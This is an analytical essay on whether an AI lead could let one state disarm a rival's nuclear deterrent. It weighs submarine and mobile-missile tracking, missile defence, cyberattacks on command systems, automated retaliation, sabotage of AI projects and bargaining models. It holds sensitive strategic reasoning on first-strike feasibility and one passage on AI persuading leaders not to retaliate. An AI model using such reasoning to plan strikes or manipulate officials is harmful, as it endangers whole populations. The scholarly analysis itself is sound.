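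A could also try to fill the oceans with drones that share what they detect. In Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026), Bruce Jones and David Victor argue that physics, for now, keeps the seas far from transparent. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), they think underwater conditions sharply limit AI-run networks of connected devices, so stealth will matter more than connectivity. Jones told Newsweek that physics limits the range, speed and amount of communication with an underwater drone (O'Connor, *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*, 2026). Better AI might let a drone follow a submarine without instructions, but the drone would still have to report where the submarine was.

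Underwater drones have also been slow to arrive. Boeing's Orca, a very large American model, is about five years late, and O'Connor reports that another, the Manta Ray, should be operational in about a decade. China has paraded several large drones, but Jones says outsiders cannot tell whether they work. Horowitz (2026), in *China's Undersea Strategy*, told a US congressional commission that China wants to challenge American undersea power with new technology but cannot yet do so. Climate change is also making the ocean a slightly better place to hide. In simulations in *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024), it shortened sonar ranges in most of the areas studied in the North Atlantic and western Pacific.

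Other experts expect submarines to lose this contest. In 2020, Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues warned in *Transparent Oceans?* that hiding them from future sensors might prove impossible. Asia Times reports a forecast by the engineer David Stupples that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s. It also describes Chinese articles about a detection system that would cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5%. Two researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, pointed out that such a system would need many layers of connected sensors and presumably a lot of data on how each target sounds. Even if the Chinese figure were right, 5% is over a hundred times higher than the chance of survival A could accept in the example above.

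Pimpale finds detection from space more promising. He thinks large constellations of satellites carrying radar or lasers could detect submarines, and underwater drones could then follow them. Stefanick accepts that radar can sometimes detect a submarine's effect on the sea surface, but he knows of no evidence that it can reliably find one moving slowly at great depth, which is how missile submarines normally hide. The drones would also need to stay in contact with A, so the limits that Jones describes would apply.

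### What American submarine hunters achieved in the Cold War

Outside experts have previously underestimated how well navies can track submarines. For much of the Cold War, most civilian analysts thought missile submarines were nearly impossible to find. Long and Green's *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* uses declassified records and later accounts to show that the US Navy was following many of them.

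Early Soviet missiles had a short range, so the submarines carrying them had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten the United States. The US Navy laid microphones on the seabed that could detect these submarines from hundreds of miles away, because sound travels far in one deep layer of the ocean. The microphones gave only a rough position, which American submarines and aircraft then searched. An American submarine could then follow a Soviet one, sometimes for its entire patrol. American submarines followed so closely that they collided with their targets at least three times in 1970.

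In the 1970s the Soviet Union introduced longer-range missiles, which let its submarines stay in defended waters near home that were too shallow for the US Navy's long-distance underwater microphones. Civilian analysts doubted that the Navy could still find the submarines, but it searched with ships towing long sonar arrays, allegedly tapped Soviet naval cables, and picked up some submarines as they left port. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled knowing where each submarine was and feeling able to do "something quite serious" to the force at very short notice.

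This history is a good reason to distrust confident public estimates, including recent reassuring ones, because a government that had learned to track its rival's submarines would be unlikely to announce it. But the history does not show that the United States could have disarmed the Soviet Union, and Long and Green take no position on whether an attack would have worked.

Some American advantages have also shrunk. A US general said in 2021 that Russia's newest attack submarines were nearly as quiet as American ones, and Stefanick infers that Russia's new missile submarines may be almost as quiet. The United States had 96 nuclear-powered attack submarines in 1985 but only 50 in 2022, and these would have many other jobs in a war. China's missile submarines are noisier, but a retired US naval intelligence officer testified in 2018 that even they were not loud enough to find with high certainty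 when a crisis began.

### Mobile land-based missiles

A truck-mounted missile can survive by moving after a satellite has photographed it, or by hiding in a tunnel or among decoys. If A loses sight of a launcher for twice as long, the area where it could be grows about fourfold, so A must either observe it very frequently or have weapons that can destroy everything over a wide area.

AI can already search satellite images much faster than people can, and it could combine them with radar data and intercepted signals. Paul Bracken's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (FPRI, 2020) argues that such advances are making the United States and other countries better able to attack mobile nuclear forces. Clouds and darkness block ordinary cameras, so most proposals for constant surveillance rely on radar satellites.

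In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, MacDonald simulated how many radar satellites a state would need to track mobile missile launchers. It would need at least 50, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars, and the system would be vulnerable to countermeasures that were cheap or already available. MacDonald concluded that radar satellites were unlikely to make mobile missiles much easier to destroy. In a 2023 talk, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald argued that other scholars had vastly underestimated the difficulty of tracking launchers because they assumed that the crews would operate them badly.

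AI weakens the finding about cost more than the finding about countermeasures. If AI made satellites ten times cheaper, the cost would fall to a few tens of billions of dollars, which a superpower could afford. But cheaper satellites would not necessarily defeat the countermeasures, and AI could help B design better ones. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) doubted that an earlier American radar plan could follow China's launchers continuously. He still thought the launchers might not survive, because the United States had enough warheads to attack large areas.

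Sceptics often cite the 1991 Gulf War, when American and allied aircraft flew about 1,500 missions against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles without a confirmed kill. Long and Green consider the comparison misleading. The Scuds weighed less than half as much as a large mobile nuclear missile, and the United States had done almost nothing beforehand to learn how Iraq used them. By contrast, it spent years studying Soviet mobile missiles, apparently with some success.

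Even so, the official goal in the 1980s was to be able to destroy at least 50–75% of the Soviet mobile force. That would have saved many American lives in a war, but it is far below the 99.97% that A needed to stop in the earlier example before it could credibly threaten to attack.

Mobile missiles are easiest to find when they stay in one place. Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep most of theirs in known garrisons in peacetime and would disperse them in a crisis. A surprise attack is therefore more dangerous to B than one it expects. But A would lose this advantage by using it to bargain, because an explicit threat to disarm B would give B a strong reason to disperse its launchers.

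### Missile defence

The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California for use against long-range missiles. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century*, they were designed to stop missiles from countries such as North Korea and Iran, not advanced Russian or Chinese ones. Pimpale gives each interceptor a 55% chance of hitting its target. If the defenders fired four at each warhead and the failures were independent, they would stop a given warhead about 96% of the time. They could fire at 11 warheads before running out of interceptors, and would have a 63% chance of stopping all 11.

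B can also add decoys, which are hard to tell apart from warheads in space. A could avoid this problem by hitting missiles in the first few minutes after launch, while their engines are still burning and before they release warheads or decoys. Interceptors have to be very close to the missiles to do this. Satellites could carry the interceptors, but satellites circle the Earth, so most of them would be too far away at any given moment.

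*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, estimates that reliably destroying a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 space-based interceptors. A modern missile with a shorter burn would require many times more. A retaliating state could also overwhelm the defense by launching many missiles at once from the same area.

AI might make interceptors much cheaper. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, defence would become cheaper than attack. But that is a hundredfold reduction, and his main forecast is a tenfold one, which would only make the two prices equal. His example also assumes that one interceptor is enough for each missile. The table compares this assumption with the figure of 1,600 for missiles launched together from one area.

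| Price of one interceptor | Cost of stopping a $1 million missile if one interceptor is enough | Cost if 1,600 are needed |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 million | $16 billion |
| $1 million | $1 million | $1.6 billion |
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $160 million |

On the higher figure, an interceptor in orbit would have to cost about $625 for A's spending on defense to match the cost of B's missile. The comparison is more favorable to A if B spreads its missiles over a wide area or launches them at different times, because they would then meet different interceptors.

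Pimpale thinks AI could bring a constellation of about 100,000 space-based interceptors within a superpower's normal defence budget. At 1,600 interceptors per missile, the constellation could stop about 62 missiles like the Hwasong-18 launched together. Pimpale expects the attacker to use it after destroying nearly all of its opponent's nuclear force, when that could be enough, but it would be far too few if the attack had missed a large part of the force.

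Some weapons would avoid these interceptors. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed torpedo, and Vladimir Putin said in July 2026 that work on it had reached the final stage. Bombers could also deliver a nuclear weapon, or agents could smuggle one into A's territory. In *Missile Defense Reimagined*, Deaile accepts that Golden Dome, the planned American shield with interceptors in space, may offer limited protection against small hostile states. Protecting A from China or Russia after a failed disarming strike would be much harder.

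### Command and communications

Nuclear states protect their ability to order a launch by having several command posts, separate radio and satellite links, and officials who can take over if the leaders die. Warning systems can also give leaders time to launch missiles from silos before an attack reaches the silos. Much less is publicly known about command and warning systems than about submarines or launchers.

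AI is already good at finding flaws in software. Pimpale cites Anthropic's Mythos, which showed it could discover vulnerabilities automatically. He thinks A is unlikely to gain outright control of B's warning system, but might confuse it, slow it down or make B's leaders doubt its reports. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly concludes that command networks have so many backups that even a very large attack would probably delay an order for minutes or hours without preventing it. A delay would help A only if A could destroy B's remaining weapons in that time.

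According to one account that Long and Green cite, American intelligence found a weakness in Soviet communications during the Cold War that would have let the United States block orders to Soviet missile forces, submarines and aircraft. The Soviet Union apparently fixed it later. Serious weaknesses can therefore exist even in a superpower's most important networks, but an attacker cannot count on a particular one lasting until it is needed. AI could also help B find its own weaknesses first, and B has the advantage of full access to its own systems.

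Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, observe that new technologies could help arsenals survive through better deception, communications and attack warning. Large groups of small satellites, for example, could keep relaying messages after an enemy destroyed some of the satellites. According to a summary by CISSM, the University of Maryland centre where they work, Fetter and Sankaran conclude that these technologies are unlikely to give either side a lasting advantage.

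A might also use very persuasive AI to try to convince B's leaders not to retaliate. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that this would work well on people without AI help, but much less well on leaders who had trustworthy AI advisers. Nobody has tested either prediction on a government facing destruction.

### The case for a sudden advantage

Pimpale and the anonymous essay accept many of these difficulties but argue that a large enough lead in AI would let one state work on all of them at once, faster than its rival could respond. According to Pimpale, an attacker must do six things: keep B from launching on warning, find and destroy submarines, find and destroy mobile launchers, destroy silos, intercept surviving missiles, and overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

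His evidence for a tenfold fall in costs comes partly from the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28–48% of their spending, and administration, legal work and sales another 21–22%. Most of this is office work that AI might automate. The remaining 31–51% pays for production, including materials, parts and technicians.

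If AI made all research and administration free, total costs would fall only by a factor of two to three. To reach a tenfold reduction, production would also have to become about 70–80% cheaper. Pimpale thinks this is possible because the price of parts reflects a lot of design and testing. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its physical components may cost only a few thousand. The cost of military products might fall even further, since they involve more paperwork and require staff with security clearances.

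More accurate missiles could help with the sixth requirement. They would allow smaller warheads, which Pimpale estimates might reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands. A's leaders might then find an attack less horrifying. The attack would also start fewer fires and so do less damage to A's own harvests.

Pimpale expects that AI will be able to automate much of the necessary software and design work by the mid-2030s, and thinks only the United States or China could then attempt all this. A state with a large enough lead would need another two to five years to finish preparing. AI's recent progress suggests the software could be ready sooner, but building and testing would still take time. Pimpale notes that faster design stops helping once engineers are waiting for experiments. For example, a ten-year programme that includes three years of physical tests would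 still take at least three years, however quickly AI does everything else.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear deterrence survived the arrival of long-range missiles because each improvement came slowly enough for rivals to adapt. The United States would have been strongly tempted to attack if it had acquired a modern intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union relied on bombers and had no nuclear-powered submarines. AI could create a similar gap by compressing decades of military research into a few years.

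The essay's claims about particular countries are more cautious. It concludes that a large AI lead would probably not let the United States overcome China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces. Russia has far more warheads but very little AI of its own, so it might eventually be unable to keep up. Smaller nuclear states have fewer weapons and would be more exposed to a disarming strike. According to the essay, nuclear weapons would mainly give a state more time, which would help little unless the state could use it to develop or obtain advanced AI.

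### Getting every part right the first time

A disarming strike can fail even if most of its parts work. In the earlier first-strike formula, A needed about a 92% chance of complete success to justify attacking for a modest prize. If success required four independent parts to all work, each would need to be about 98% reliable. If each were 90% reliable, all four would work only 66% of the time.

Pimpale could object, and would be partly right, that not every part of the plan is essential. He considers missile defence the part that makes the whole plan viable, but interceptors can make up for only small failures elsewhere, such as a launcher that A failed to find. If another part of the plan failed and B received early warning, B could launch hundreds of missiles together, which would give the defence its hardest task.

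The strongest theoretical argument against relying on AI here comes from Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which Lin (2025) reviews in *More Data Is Not the Answer*. Geist thinks no computer, however powerful, can guarantee a complete picture of the battlefield. One reason is that some of the data will be wrong, because sensors break and the enemy plants false information. To decide which reports to ignore, A needs a theory about which sources are reliable, and it cannot check that theory using only the same doubtful reports.

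Geist's other reason is that the number of possible interpretations grows extremely fast with the number of launchers. If a satellite detects ten launchers, loses them behind clouds and later detects ten again, there are about 3.6 million ways to match the two sets of sightings. With twenty launchers, there are more than two billion billion. Good algorithms can find the best match between two sets without trying every possibility. But combining many uncertain sightings from different sensors can be much harder, and an answer is useless if it arrives after the launchers have moved.

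Lin points out two ways around the computational difficulty. Results about computational difficulty usually concern the worst case, and real situations may be easier. A may also be able to use an approximate answer, which takes far less time to calculate. The computational argument is therefore weaker than the one about unreliable data, particularly if AI discovers better algorithms. But approximation is riskier here than in most military planning, because if A is right about 295 of 300 warheads, the other five could still destroy several of its cities.

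AI could also make the data worse. Karadeniz (2025), in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, explains Geist's "fog-of-war machines" as systems that combine AI-generated fakes with false signals and radar deception. B could use them to make A see launchers that did not exist or miss ones that did. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts this view with that of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who think superintelligent AI could create temporary opportunities for a disarming strike. The two views differ on whether AI would help the side searching for weapons more than the side hiding them.

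Testing favours the side that is hiding its forces. Lin explains that B knows its own forces better than A does and can simulate attacks to find out which countermeasures work. A has to plan its attack without knowing which countermeasures B will use. If B changes its decoys or communications the week before the attack, some of A's preparation may be out of date, and A may not realise it.

A can still run partial tests. It can practise against its own submarines, fire interceptors at its own missiles, and test its tracking on B's real forces in peacetime, as American submarines did for years by following Soviet ones. None of this would replace the full trial that A cannot run, and an AI simulation would repeat any mistakes in A's intelligence about B. CISSM reports Fetter and Sankaran's warning that states may become falsely confident if they adopt new technologies without accounting for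 their limitations.

### What a rival would notice

B might not notice if A used new software to analyse the sonar recordings, satellite images or intercepted messages it already collects. This could give A an advantage within months. Sanchez found that this kind of improvement would help against submarines, though only modestly. American success in the Cold War came from combining several sources of information, so several modest improvements might add up to more than B expected.

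New sensors and interceptors are much harder to hide. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028. The Trump administration estimated that building Golden Dome would take three years, which *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers generous. B could watch A put thousands of satellites into orbit. B might not know how well they worked, but it would have years to prepare in case they worked well.

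A state could try to disguise military satellites as civilian ones. Pimpale thinks secrecy would give B less time to develop countermeasures, but spies might expose the plan, and a hidden capability gives A no leverage. If A prepared openly, B might give in without a war, but it would also have a chance to fix its weaknesses before A was ready. Pimpale expects A's better AI to keep it ahead in this contest, while Geist expects AI to be most useful to the side developing countermeasures.

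## How a threatened nuclear state would respond

In the earlier calculations, B could only concede or wait when A threatened to disarm it. But A would need years to build the satellites and interceptors for a disarming strike, and B could use those years to make the strike fail. B would then concede only if its countermeasures cost more than the concession or could not be ready in time.

B's task is also easier than A's. In the earlier example, B had 300 warheads, each with a 0.01% chance of arriving. A expected 0.03 arrivals and could credibly threaten war, but the threat would not have been credible if A had expected more than 0.09. B could therefore make the threat no longer credible by raising the expected number of arrivals by a little over 0.06, without making its whole arsenal safe again.

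### More warheads, decoys and new delivery systems

Building more warheads is the simplest response, but a weak one against a very capable attacker. B would have to triple its arsenal to 900 warheads to raise the expected number that get through to 0.09. One extra weapon with a 10% chance of getting through would do slightly more. B gains most from weapons that A's plan doesn't cover, such as Russia's Poseidon torpedo.

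*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) lists nuclear-powered cruise missiles and hypersonic glide vehicles among the systems Russia is developing to get around missile defences. It also lists a nuclear-armed anti-satellite weapon, which could threaten the satellites that A would need to find launchers and intercept missiles.

Decoys make A waste weapons. If B hid 100 mobile launchers among 300 convincing decoys and A could strike 200 targets, A would leave about 50 real launchers untouched. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon also expects a defender to move its forces at random and to disconnect important computers from outside networks.

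All these measures raise c_A, and they add little escalation risk because B's leaders can still take their time before using a weapon. Dispersal is riskier, since launchers leaving their garrisons could look like preparation for an attack. It is harder to say how long A's advantage would last. *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (Bracken, 2026) argues that no technological advantage lasts very long, because rivals copy it or come up with something better. But Bracken also thinks that AI is already making mobile forces easier to track.

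### Launching on warning

B could also plan to fire its missiles as soon as its sensors detected an attack, before A's weapons landed. If B launched 100 warheads and A intercepted 97% of them, three would arrive, more than thirty times the number A could accept. This option requires few new weapons, so B could adopt it quickly.

The danger is a false alarm. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that the system had malfunctioned and told his superiors so. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that an AI warning system would have to learn from simulated attacks, because there are almost no real ones. Operators who trusted it too much might fail to question a warning the way Petrov did. But better software could also detect a launch sooner, which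 would give leaders more time to check.

A would share the risk of a false alarm. Suppose the dispute is over a territory, 310 warheads could reach A's cities, and B's new launch policy adds a 0.1% yearly chance of accidental war. On the earlier figures, A's expected loss is 0.31 of the territory's value each year. Within two years, that loss would exceed the 0.45 A could hope to gain by threatening to disarm B.

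### Delegated and automated retaliation

Some plans for a disarming strike rely on cutting B's leaders off from their forces. Suppose A's attack would leave 30 warheads intact but had a 99.8% chance of blocking the order to fire them. A would expect 0.06 warheads to arrive on average, few enough to make its threat credible. But if B had authorised local commanders to fire without orders, and half of them did, they would launch 15 warheads.

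American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances, according to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025). The Soviet Union built a semi-automatic system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once switched on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a bunker. Horowitz notes that accounts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

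A fully automatic system could also make up for a lack of will, because a computer programmed to retaliate would fire even if B's leaders would not. If A destroyed most of B's weapons with accurate strikes that killed few civilians, B's leaders might not fire their last warheads, because they would still have cities to lose. A might attack because it expected them to hold back.

#### An experiment on automated threats

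In their August 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz warn that a state could use automated nuclear launch for aggression as well as defence. For example, Russia might invade a neighbour and announce that its computers would launch nuclear weapons if NATO intervened. Such a threat normally lacks credibility, but automation would take the final decision away from a person who might back down.

The article draws on three survey experiments that Schwartz and Horowitz describe in *Delegating Destruction* (2026). Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically. In both versions, British and American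 intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

The first experiment, in September 2023, randomly gave 800 British citizens one of the two versions. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than the others did, and the chance of accidental nuclear use about 13 points higher. Twenty per cent of them strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 10.9% of the others. The second experiment, with about 1,060 citizens, used milder wording. The automated threat was again more credible, but its effect on willingness to defy Putin was no longer statistically significant.

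In the third experiment, 117 members of the British parliament answered questions about both versions, in random order. Support for defying Putin was about nine points lower when the threat was automated, even though the members put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39% in both cases. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that members may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated system, or may have found backing down from it easier to justify to voters.

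These results are modest evidence that automation would help B. Between 42% and 47% of respondents in the first experiment still supported defying Putin. The scenario also removed a doubt that real governments would have about whether B had switched on such a system or was only claiming to. On the other hand, B would be threatening to retaliate against an attack on its own nuclear forces, which is easier to believe than a threat made to protect an invasion. Automation would be useless if A destroyed the weapons.

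#### Which states would take these risks

Horowitz argues that the less confident a state is in its second-strike force, the more dangerously it will use AI in its nuclear systems. Automation offers speed and endurance but may be unreliable. A government that fears losing its nuclear forces in the first hour might accept that risk, while one that is sure its submarines would survive has little reason to. Horowitz names North Korea and Pakistan as states that might be tempted, and connects Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons to its weaker conventional forces. Authoritarian governments may also favor automation because they distrust their own soldiers.

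If Horowitz is right, A's growing ability to disarm B would itself raise the risk of escalation. The effect would be strongest for small arsenals, which are also the ones A has the best chance of destroying. Horowitz accepts that there is hardly any evidence yet, and gives reasons for doubt: armed forces want their weapons to work, and leaders want to keep control of them. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that AI for nuclear operations is not currently a priority for the Pentagon. China agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans must control nuclear weapons, but Russia has made no such pledge.

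### Sabotage of A's AI projects

B could attack the source of A's advantage instead of protecting its own weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence based on this threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state made a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert interference in training runs and escalating as far as physical attacks on data centres. Knowing this, no state would make the attempt. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that threatened states would be inclined to sabotage such projects anyway, and that agreed rules could make the resulting standoff stable.

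Sabotage would delay A's advantage, and stealing A's models would shrink it. Neither would raise c_A directly, but B could use the extra time to improve its forces.

Critics doubt that the threat would be credible. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps that a rival may not see. A government would struggle to say which step justified an attack. It also couldn't be sure that sabotage would work, since A could rebuild data centres or move training elsewhere. Their most serious objection is that A could deter the sabotage. In 2018, for example, the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

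The expected harm from nuclear war, which limits A's threats against B, therefore also deters B from attacking A's laboratories. Suppose B expects its share to fall from 0.5 to 0.05 once A can disarm it, and an attack on A's data centres has an even chance of preventing this permanently. The attack is then worth 0.225 of the stake to B. If B's government is fighting for survival and the harm from nuclear war would equal three times the stake, it should attack only if the risk of escalation is below 7.5%. If it values the stake only as much as it would a piece of territory, that limit is 0.025%. Delaying A is worth far less than stopping it permanently. At a discount rate of 4%, a one-year delay would justify a risk of only about 0.6%, even if the attack were sure to succeed and B's survival were at stake.

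A defender of the proposal replied in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article that states could agree on clearer limits, such as a ban on using thousands of AI systems to automate AI research. Such automation would probably take months and be visible from outside. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also treats states' ability to monitor dangerous progress and stop it in time as a key assumption. The title of AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* refers to the difficulty of this monitoring.

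*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, the situation would be dangerously unstable because only the threat of missile strikes would remain. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr also expects each side to watch the other with near paranoia, ready to start a war over ambiguous signs.

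### When B would attack before A was ready

A could try to prevent all these responses by promising not to exploit its advantage. B would have little reason to believe this, because A would have to keep the promise even after B had lost the ability to retaliate. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that such a shift in power can cause war even if both sides know each other's strength exactly.

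In Powell's model, A's chance of winning is p now and will soon rise by Δ. War destroys a fraction d of the stake, so fighting now is worth (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. Once A is stronger, it will accept no less than its new value for war, (p + Δ)(1 − d), whatever it promised earlier. The most B can expect to keep is therefore 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d). If both sides are patient, B does better to attack now when

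Δ(1 − d) > d.

If war would destroy 10% of the stake, an 11-point rise in A's chance of winning is about enough to cause an attack. If it would destroy 30%, the rise must exceed 43 points. If it would destroy half or more, no rise is large enough.

Powell's d can't exceed 1, but nuclear damage can be many times the stake. The same reasoning with separate costs for each side gives

p₁ − p₀ > c_A + c_B,

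where p₀ and p₁ are A's chances of winning now and later. B's cost, c_B, is what war would cost it today. A's cost, c_A, is what war would cost A later, when it can disarm B. An AI lead that reduces c_A therefore makes a preventive attack by B more likely, because it lets A demand more later.

But A's own nuclear weapons keep B's cost of war, c_B, high. Suppose A's chance of winning will rise from 0.50 to 0.95 while its own cost of war, c_A, falls to 0.05. B should attack only if war today would cost it less than 0.40 of the stake. For a government that values its survival at 30 million lives and faces 900 warheads, all-out war costs three times the stake, so it should not start one. It might start a conventional war if it thought the risk of escalation to all-out war was below about 13%. In a dispute over a territory, the risk would have to be below about 0.04%.

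B's leaders may not reason this way, especially if they expect to die after a defeat. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller adds that fear of a disarming strike could motivate a preventive attack even if such a strike were technically impossible.

#### Striking first in a crisis

Powell derives a similar condition for cases where attacking first improves a state's chance of winning. If a state wins with probability p + f when it attacks first and p − f when its rival does, peace breaks down when 2f(1 − d) > d, where d is the share of the stake that war destroys. For example, if whoever attacks first has a 75% chance of winning, peace breaks down when war would destroy less than a third of the stake.

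The common argument that a state about to lose its nuclear weapons must use them makes sense only if using them would reduce the harm to that state. Suppose A's disarming attack would do B damage worth ten times the stake, and a full nuclear exchange would do thirty times. B should then not fire first, even if it is certain that A is about to attack, because it would get revenge but lose its remaining cities. Frightened or humiliated leaders might still fire, and a launch-on-warning policy would commit B in advance to something similar.

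#### A's temptation to act before its advantage ends

A may feel the same pressure if it expects B to recover. Suppose A can disarm B only during the next three years, before B's new forces are ready. B could offer A the whole stake for those three years, but A's share would then fall back to 0.5. At a discount rate of 4%, this offer is worth only 0.56 of the stake to A. With a 95% chance of winning, A would prefer war if it expected costs below 0.39 of the stake.

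To satisfy A, B would have to give up something it couldn't take back later, such as territory that A could then defend with its own nuclear weapons. Having only a short advantage therefore makes A less willing to accept promises and more likely to demand lasting concessions, which are the hardest for B to make.

### Whether B could adapt in time

METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, rates tasks by how long they take skilled people. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that the length of tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Most of the tasks involve software.

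Nuclear forces grow far more slowly. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, China is on course to go from about 600 warheads to about 1,500 by 2035. If the chance of each warhead getting past A fell tenfold every year, that nine-year buildup would offset only about five months of A's progress.

METR's estimate doesn't show that weapons will improve this fast. A would still have to build, test and launch its equipment, which Pimpale expects to take two to five years even with a large lead in AI. B would have the same years to respond, and its own AI to help. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States. If the length of tasks AI can handle grows tenfold a year, a six-month lag means B's models can handle tasks about a third as long as A's. They may still be good enough to help B find weaknesses in its command system or design better decoys. But if progress accelerated,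 a six-month lag would mean a much larger gap in ability.

Some of B's replies also take longer than others. B would need many years to build new submarines, but it could order commanders to launch on warning, or delegate authority to them, much sooner. If A moves quickly, B may not have time to build forces that are safe enough to wait out a false alarm, and may have to rely on the replies most likely to start a war by accident. In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues instead that a long period of uncertainty about who is ahead is the greater danger, and that faster, more open development could reduce misjudgements. Openness would help B choose its reply, but B would still need years to build submarines.

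### Settlement, arms race or war

The cost of B's cheapest reliable countermeasure limits what A can gain. If B could restore its deterrent in time at a cost of 0.1 of the stake, it would have no reason to concede more than that to stop A's programme. An arms race is therefore likely when B has time to adapt and A asks for more than adapting would cost. The race might last decades. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. If B could no longer afford the race, it would concede rather than attack, given costs of nuclear war as high as those above.

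A settlement becomes likely if B believes A can nearly disarm it, B cannot recover before A is ready, and B expects A to stop after getting what it asked for. The last condition is hard to meet. Suppose A asks B to reduce its share of the stake from 0.5 to 0.3, and a disarming attack would do B harm equal to ten times the whole stake. If B thinks refusal carries a 5% chance of attack, it should concede only if doing so would reduce that chance to about 3% or less. If conceding would leave the danger unchanged, B should keep its share and spend its money on countermeasures.

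War could start in several ways even though neither side wanted a nuclear exchange. A might attack because its advantage was about to end and B could offer nothing lasting. B might attack A's laboratories or satellites and misjudge how A would respond. A false alarm could also trigger a launch by forces that B had made quicker to launch.

#### Assurances that B could believe

A promise about how A will use its AI is hard to check. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the RAND collection that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need access to a state's most sensitive secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards that make military systems recognisable. B could check limits on hardware more easily. If A agreed to keep only a few interceptors in orbit, for example, B could count them and would have years of warning if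 A began to build more.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China pledge not to attack each other's AI projects, share information about them and show restraint in using new capabilities. Each would also spread out and protect its own AI infrastructure. Mazarr accepts that pledges alone would not overcome the mistrust between them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making AI systems resilient enough to discourage attacks. Resilience would protect A from B's sabotage, but it would not reassure B about its nuclear forces.

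Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, which would make these arrangements easier to keep. In Powell's model, a preventive attack requires a shift in power that is large relative to the cost of war and too fast for the two sides to adjust the terms. If power shifted in many small steps, they could renegotiate along the way.

Some measures would lower the risk of accidents without settling the dispute. Horowitz suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modelled on the one that American and Soviet navies used to manage dangerous encounters at sea. A could also help B improve its early-warning system, so that B would feel less need to automate its response.

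B would most value an assurance that its retaliatory force will survive. A could offer to stop short of being able to disarm B in return for a limited, lasting concession, and both would save the cost of an arms race. But once B's force was safe, A could not use the same threat again.
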